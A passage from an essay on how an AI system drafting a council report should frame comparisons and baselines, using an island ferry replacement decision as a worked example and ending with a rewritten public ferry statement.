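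The system has good reason to follow the officer's wishes. The officer knows what the council has to decide, and a system that answers a different question is not much use. But islanders will also read the report, and they had no part in writing the question. Leaving the choice to the system is also risky, because its developer's default could affect thousands of reports. A bad default would therefore have much more influence than one biased official.

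The affected people can't simply choose the baseline either, because they may disagree. A hotel owner may care most about days without any ferry, while a commuter cares about the early crossing. The best arrangement is probably a public minimum set of comparisons that neither the officer nor the system can remove. It would include a comparison with the outcome without the plan, and any other comparison that shows a substantial loss for a group. The officer could add comparisons and decide which to discuss first. Somebody would still have to define "substantial", preferably before the council knows who will lose.

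Such a rule does not settle which options appear in the table. A Green Book shortlist usually has about five, but three of them are the preferred plan and its more and less ambitious versions. Every option except business as usual must meet the proposal's objectives, so if the objective is "buy a new ferry", refurbishing the old one cannot be shortlisted. The Green Book recommends stating objectives as outcomes where possible, and an objective such as "keep the island connected" would allow refurbishment. HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025* found that business cases typically address how best to carry out a project, not whether it is the right project for the area.

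An AI system can help by suggesting options that staff have overlooked. It should make clear that nobody has studied these options in detail, as with the option of night doctors at the hospital. Public consultation can also bring in options, as well as objections to the baseline, as it did in the Wyoming coal review.

### The ferry statement, rewritten

Here is a version the council could publish:

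> We expect that in five years the island will have no ferry on about 25 days a year with the new boat, and on about 50 if we keep the old one and repair it as we do now. The figure for the old boat could be from 30 to 70. There are now 20 such days a year. The new boat would make four crossings a day instead of six. Last year we cut the number from eight, so the two decisions together would halve it. The new boat would cost £6 million a year, compared with £5 million for the old one. For £7 million, we could refurbish the old boat and hire a relief boat, which would keep six crossings and leave about 15 days without a ferry. We have not studied other options.

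This is several times as long as the original sentence, and many people will read only a headline. A one-sentence version could be "With the new ferry, days without a service will rise from 20 a year to about 25, instead of about 50 with the old one, but there will be four crossings a day instead of six."
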